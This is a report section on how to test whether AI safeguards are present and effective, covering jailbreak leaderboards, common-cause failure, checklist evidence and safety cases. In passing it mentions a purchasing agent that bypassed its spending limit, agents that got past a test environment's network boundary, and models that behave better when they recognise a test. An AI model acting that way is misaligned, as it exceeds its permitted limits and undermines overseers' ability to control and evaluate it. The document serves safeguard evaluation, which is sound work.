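The test for a developer is whether, before releasing the weights, it tested a copy of the model that it had trained to stop refusing dangerous requests, and published the results. The assessor must see the test records and the published results. The test for a deployer is whether its live system has a classifier that checks every request before it reaches the model and that neither users nor the model can switch off. The assessor must see the live configuration and the log of a blocked test request. If either piece of evidence for a test is missing, the answer for that test is "not shown".

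Mistral could pass the first criterion without controlling what its customers do, and each customer would have to pass the second criterion for its own system.

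## What a pass does not show

An agent that passes a presence test has the safeguard the criterion describes. Customers usually also want to know whether the safeguard would stop the harm if the model made a mistake or an attacker tried to get around it. A pass is weak evidence that it would, while a fail is fairly strong evidence that it wouldn't.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, and the safeguard that matters holds in 500 of them. Of those 500, 95% pass the presence test. The other 5% fail, perhaps because their developers used a good design that the criterion's author hadn't thought of. Of the 500 agents whose safeguard doesn't hold, 60% pass anyway, because the safeguard exists but has a flaw or leaves another route open.

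| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard holds | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Safeguard doesn't hold | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

The safeguard holds in 475 of the 775 agents that pass, so a pass raises the chance that it holds from 50% to 61%. It holds in only 25 of the 225 that fail, so a fail lowers the chance to 11%. A fail changes the chance more because a missing safeguard can't stop anything, while there are many ways an existing one might not work.

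A pass is so uninformative because 60% of flawed systems also pass. If the criterion required better evidence and only 20% of them passed, a pass would raise the chance that a system is good to 83%. If the criterion instead passed every good system but still passed 60% of the flawed ones, that chance would be only 62.5%.

How much a result changes the odds also depends on how many agents have a working safeguard to begin with. If the safeguard held in 90% of the agents, a pass would raise the chance that it holds in a given agent only to 93%, while a fail would lower it to 53%. Because the safeguard would still hold in just over half of the failing agents, the insurer should look at why an agent failed before refusing cover.

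### FAR.AI's minimum standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It defines a set of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) that a leading model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the standard as a floor, meaning a model can meet it and still be insecure, while one that fails it can be broken with techniques that competing models already resist.

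This is an effectiveness test, since FAR.AI attacks the models, but as with a presence test, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, while an unsuccessful one is evidence only about that jailbreak and others like it. FAR.AI didn't try every known attack, and its main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort.

FAR.AI also ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Two models withstood every attack, and the other two were jailbroken for under $300 each. The cost differed by more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models.

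The ranking doesn't show whether the two weaker models had weak safeguards or lacked some altogether. It records whether models give harmful answers, and a model with a poor filter can give the same answers as a model without one.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Google DeepMind and xAI make the two weaker models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind uses classifiers and that xAI says it has filters, though with little detail in either case. If similar filters were running on the versions FAR.AI tested, they were weak. But FAR.AI says that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, which suggests that some particular defences were missing. Both could be true, for example if a developer screened what users send but not what the model writes.

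An assessor with access to the live system could determine whether it has a filter by tracing a request from the user to the model and back, listing each component that can block it. The developer would then know whether to install a filter or improve the existing one.

### How a pass can mislead

**The safeguard may be off in the configuration people use.** One version of a model may refuse a request that another version answers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. An assessor can run the same probe in every configuration and record a separate result for each.

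SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for two versions of a model before release. One is as close as possible to the version people will use, including its tools and safeguards. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so SecureBio can measure what the model could do if someone got past them. A result from the unprotected version helps estimate the danger, but it isn't evidence about any safeguard.

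**Another route avoids the safeguard.** The usual sign is a harm that leaves no trace at the enforcement point. When the purchasing agent bypassed its spending limit by ordering through a supplier's website, the paper it ordered arrived, but the payment service had no record of the order.

The assessor can reduce this risk by telling testers to cause the harm in any way they can, instead of asking them to defeat the payment service's check. But some ways to cause the harm don't involve the system. As FAR.AI points out, someone refused by one model can try another company's model, so even an excellent safeguard may not prevent the harm.

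**The safeguard may have changed since the test.** Signs of this are that the exported settings no longer match the copy stored with the result, or that a probe the system used to refuse now succeeds. Repeating the presence test after each change, as Fahmy suggests for sandboxes, catches this.

An unchanged safeguard can also become less effective as attackers learn more about it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release. The developer estimates the risk a month ahead because it expects repairs to take up to a month. The month is only an example, but assessors can use the same reasoning to choose an expiry date for a pass. The time until the next test plus the time needed for repairs should be shorter than the time in which the risk could become unacceptable.

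A system may pass because its developer built it to the checklist. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more than the law allowed. A developer could do something similar by accident. If passing requires that a connection to one test address be refused, an engineer in a hurry may block that address and little else.

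A small variation on the published probe, such as a different address, a different amount or an unannounced date, usually exposes a token component. Assessors can also keep some probes secret. Criteria that name a property are harder to satisfy with a token component.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim in their argument that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. This claim matters less for a structural safeguard such as a firewall, which blocks the connection however the model behaves.

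### Safeguards that fail together

A scorecard can also mislead when two safeguards each deserve a pass, because readers will tend to assume that if one fails, the other will probably work. That assumption is reasonable only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Nuclear engineers have a pass/fail rule for backups called the single-failure criterion. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general design criteria for power plants, a safety system must still do its job after any one component fails. Several failures caused by one event count as a single failure. Two cooling pumps on the same power cable don't satisfy the rule, because losing the cable stops both.

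An assessor can apply the rule to an agent by disabling one component at a time in a test copy and attempting the forbidden action each time. Suppose the payment service and the bank each check that an employee has approved any large refund. With either check turned off, the other should still block an unapproved refund of €5,000. But if both checks read the same list of approvers, someone who adds a false name to the list defeats both. The assessor should therefore treat the list as a component and tamper with it too.

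The single-failure criterion doesn't give the probability that both safeguards fail. Engineers often estimate this with the beta-factor model, which divides failures into those that affect one channel (here, one safeguard) and those that affect every channel at once. If *q* is the chance that a given channel fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, then for two channels:

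> chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance of a common failure. The second is the chance that both fail separately. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are completely independent, β is zero and both fail 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared:

> 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

If two safeguards share one failure in ten, a joint failure is about 11 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Nearly all of the resulting 0.11% comes from the shared failures, so a third safeguard of the same kind would lower it only to 0.10%. Keeping two safeguards but reducing the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth of each one's failures would lower it to 0.02%.

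Common causes of failure are easy to find in AI systems. Two classifiers may come from the same base model, or one administrator's account may control both the firewall and the logs. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer uses one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, and has also trained the model to refuse. All three safeguards learn from the same collection of reported jailbreaks, so an attack unlike anything in the collection could get past all of them.

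A scorecard can include a criterion for this: "The assessor has listed the software, training data, accounts and administrators that the two safeguards share, and neither the agent nor any single person can use a shared item to disable both." To check this, the assessor needs to compare the configurations of both safeguards.

Measuring β directly takes a lot of testing. In 1,000 random attempts, two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together about 0.1 times on average, while two that share a tenth of their failures would fail together about 1.1 times. A test of that size would often give the same result for both pairs. With 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers of joint failures are about 1 and 11, which are much easier to tell apart.

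The formula also depends on failures being accidental. That is reasonable for pumps, but an attacker who finds a gap that two classifiers share will use it repeatedly. The 0.11% is a fair estimate of how often an agent's random mistakes get through, but a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Evidence from surgery and open-source software

Hospitals have more experience than AI companies in testing whether a checklist reduces harm. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first incision. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

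Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, about half of them performed before the hospital adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. After adoption, the rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

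The two results conflict less than they appear to. The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the gain at its eight hospitals. Those hospitals had also volunteered, and local teams trained their staff. Ontario's hospitals began with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and the uncertainty in that study still allows for a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The evidence suggests that a checklist can help when staff actually use it, but a high rate of reported use doesn't guarantee a benefit.

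The Ontario result applies best to AI safeguards that depend on people's attention, such as approval by an employee, who may not read what they approve. It applies less well to a firewall, which blocks connections whether or not anyone is paying attention. Surgical teams also don't face an opponent who studies the checklist for gaps.

A closer comparison is Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that inspects public software projects for security practices. It scores each practice from 0 to 10, largely by testing automatically whether safeguards are present. One check, for example, looks for settings that prevent anyone from changing the main code without review.

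*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Scorecard results predict how many vulnerabilities people report in packages from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code. Active maintenance, code review, protection of the main code and a published security policy mattered most in the study's models. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

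Popular, well-run projects attract more people who look for flaws, and they make flaws easier to report. A neglected package may have dozens of vulnerabilities that nobody has looked for. The study therefore does not show that code review makes software less secure. It is weak evidence about whether the practices work, but good evidence that an overall score predicts reported vulnerabilities poorly.

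The same problem would affect a study of AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research into whether organisations that score well on security assessments have fewer incidents. A company with thorough monitoring will detect incidents that a careless one misses, so its record could look worse. A fairer comparison would give outside testers the same time and access at each company and count what they find. *AI Security Priorities* also recommends checking whether assessments find real vulnerabilities and whether different assessors agree. Both questions can be answered without incident reports.

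### Vassilev's proof

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, published in June 2026, announces a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, that safeguards can always be beaten. He says that some prompt can always potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system". Some people might argue that this makes testing safeguards futile.

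Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He treats each guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the program can verify. His main theorem is that no checker can verify every true statement about forbidden prompts.

The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the lengths of computer programs:

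1. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so some of them can't come from any program that short.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this for at least one prompt, by accepting a proof that every program that prints it is longer than *n* bits.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, then prints the prompt in question.
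4. This program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever *n* is, and writing down *n* itself takes few bits, about 20 for a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. The program has now printed a prompt that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof.

The argument shows that a checker can't verify certain facts about how long a program must be to print a given prompt. This doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, because a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem also applies to a filter that refuses every prompt, which is useless but lets no harmful prompt through.

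Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The proof searches only those prompts, so it never produces one that the policy fails to block.

His practical conclusion is still well supported, because attackers keep defeating content filters. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He also points out that language is ambiguous. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break a bank's encryption. As with Oma's edited form, a filter that receives only the words has to treat all three alike.

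Even if Vassilev's result were sound, it is unclear whether it would apply to a structural safeguard that removes a resource instead of judging content. He counts network-level and system-level protections as guardrails, along with approval steps, which would include most of the safeguards on a scorecard for agents. But in his conclusion he limits the theorems to systems that contain undesirable information "that has to be protected from extracting through prompting".

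On the narrower reading, which fits the proof better, the theorems don't apply to a machine without a network connection, because the missing connection doesn't sort prompts into good and bad. No prompt can make a program send data through hardware that isn't there. Likewise, a payment account with €500 and no credit can't pay out €5,000, however persuasive the customer is. These safeguards can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a forgotten second account, and an assessor can look for those.

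A developer can sometimes remove the information too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes methods that alter a model's weights or training so that it lacks dangerous biological knowledge, for example by filtering its training data. If such a method worked completely, no prompt could extract that knowledge. An effectiveness test is needed to find out whether it worked, because nobody can list the knowledge a model contains by inspecting its weights.

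Removing resources isn't always possible. A support agent has to read customers' messages and write replies, so something must judge whether a reply is acceptable. For that part of the system, NIST's advice is sensible whether or not the proof is right. NIST recommends that testers search constantly for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against them, and organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Structural safeguards are the main way to limit damage. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which is close to what FAR.AI measures.

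### Combining presence and effectiveness tests

The insurer from the start of this section could send the 775 agents that passed the presence test to a red team, a group that tries to cause the harm. Suppose 95% of the agents whose safeguard holds pass this second test, and 15% of the others also pass because the red team misses their flaws. About 451 agents whose safeguard holds would then pass both tests, along with 45 whose safeguard doesn't. The chance that an agent's safeguard holds is 61% if it has passed only the presence test and 91% if it has passed both.

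This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose 100 of the 300 flawed agents passed the presence test only because the assessor examined a test copy with better settings than the live system. If the red team attacks the same copy, all 100 will probably pass again, which would lower the figure from 91% to 78%. The red team should therefore confirm for itself which configuration it is attacking.

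Each test also helps to interpret the other's result:

| | The red team can't cause the harm | The red team causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard present** | The safeguard may be working. Check the logs to confirm that it blocked the attempts. | The safeguard is weak, or another route avoids it. |
| **Safeguard absent** | Something else stopped the harm, perhaps the model's training. A new model could remove that protection. | The developer needs to add the safeguard. |
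| **Not shown** | The result can't be credited to this safeguard. | The system is unsafe, but the cause is unknown. |

A safeguard can be present and still fail, as when agents got past the network boundary of OpenAI's test environment to reach Hugging Face.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers that want to show their safeguards prevent misuse:

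1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including whom they must stop. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks".
2. List the safeguards planned for the deployed system. Some stop people with access from getting harmful results, some keep people out entirely, and some maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, with outsiders producing or reviewing some of it.
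4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

The process concentrates on effectiveness, but a presence test fits between the second and third steps. The list contains what the developer plans to use, so someone should confirm that each item is running in the deployed system before a red team spends weeks attacking it. A presence test also belongs in the fourth step. It takes much less work than red-teaming, so a developer can repeat it daily and bring the red team back when something has changed, since the red team's last result is useful only while the safeguards it attacked are in place.

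Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the institute, connect these tests to an estimate of harm in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their red team measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and they use a model to estimate from this how many people would give up.

A simplified example shows how this works. Imagine 100 people who want to write a damaging computer virus, and assume that anyone who spends enough time succeeds:

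| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 12 months | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4 months | 30 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 5 months to get around | 9 months | 10 |

The assistant adds 25 successful attempts without safeguards but only 5 with them, and the developer compares the 5 with the limit it set in advance. If the safeguards are off on one cloud platform, anybody who can use that platform needs only four months, and the estimate for those users goes back to 25. Clymer and colleagues' argument therefore includes two claims that presence tests can support: the safeguards in the evaluation were no stronger than those in deployment, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

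The developer tests most safeguards together, so the results already include any shared failures. Account bans are handled separately because constant bans would interrupt the red team. During the main test, testers are told when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one, which a different team measures. The final estimate still depends on experts' guesses about how long people would persist.

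In its proposal on biological misuse, GovAI asks developers for results that people can compare across companies. Developers would report how safeguards perform on shared tests, how easily someone can bypass them, how the model performs after a bypass, and how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests. Without that last figure, a company could get an excellent result by refusing every question about biology. Where a company relaxes restrictions for vetted scientists, GovAI wants other oversight to make up for it.

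GovAI says that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how results for all these parts could form "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. Presence tests could check for access controls and monitoring, and red teams could test how well the whole system resists attack.

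The levels would need gates. Without them, a strong filter could make up for missing access controls. The levels would also need evidence about which combinations of safeguards work, which is scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend an ideal combination in its taxonomy because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.
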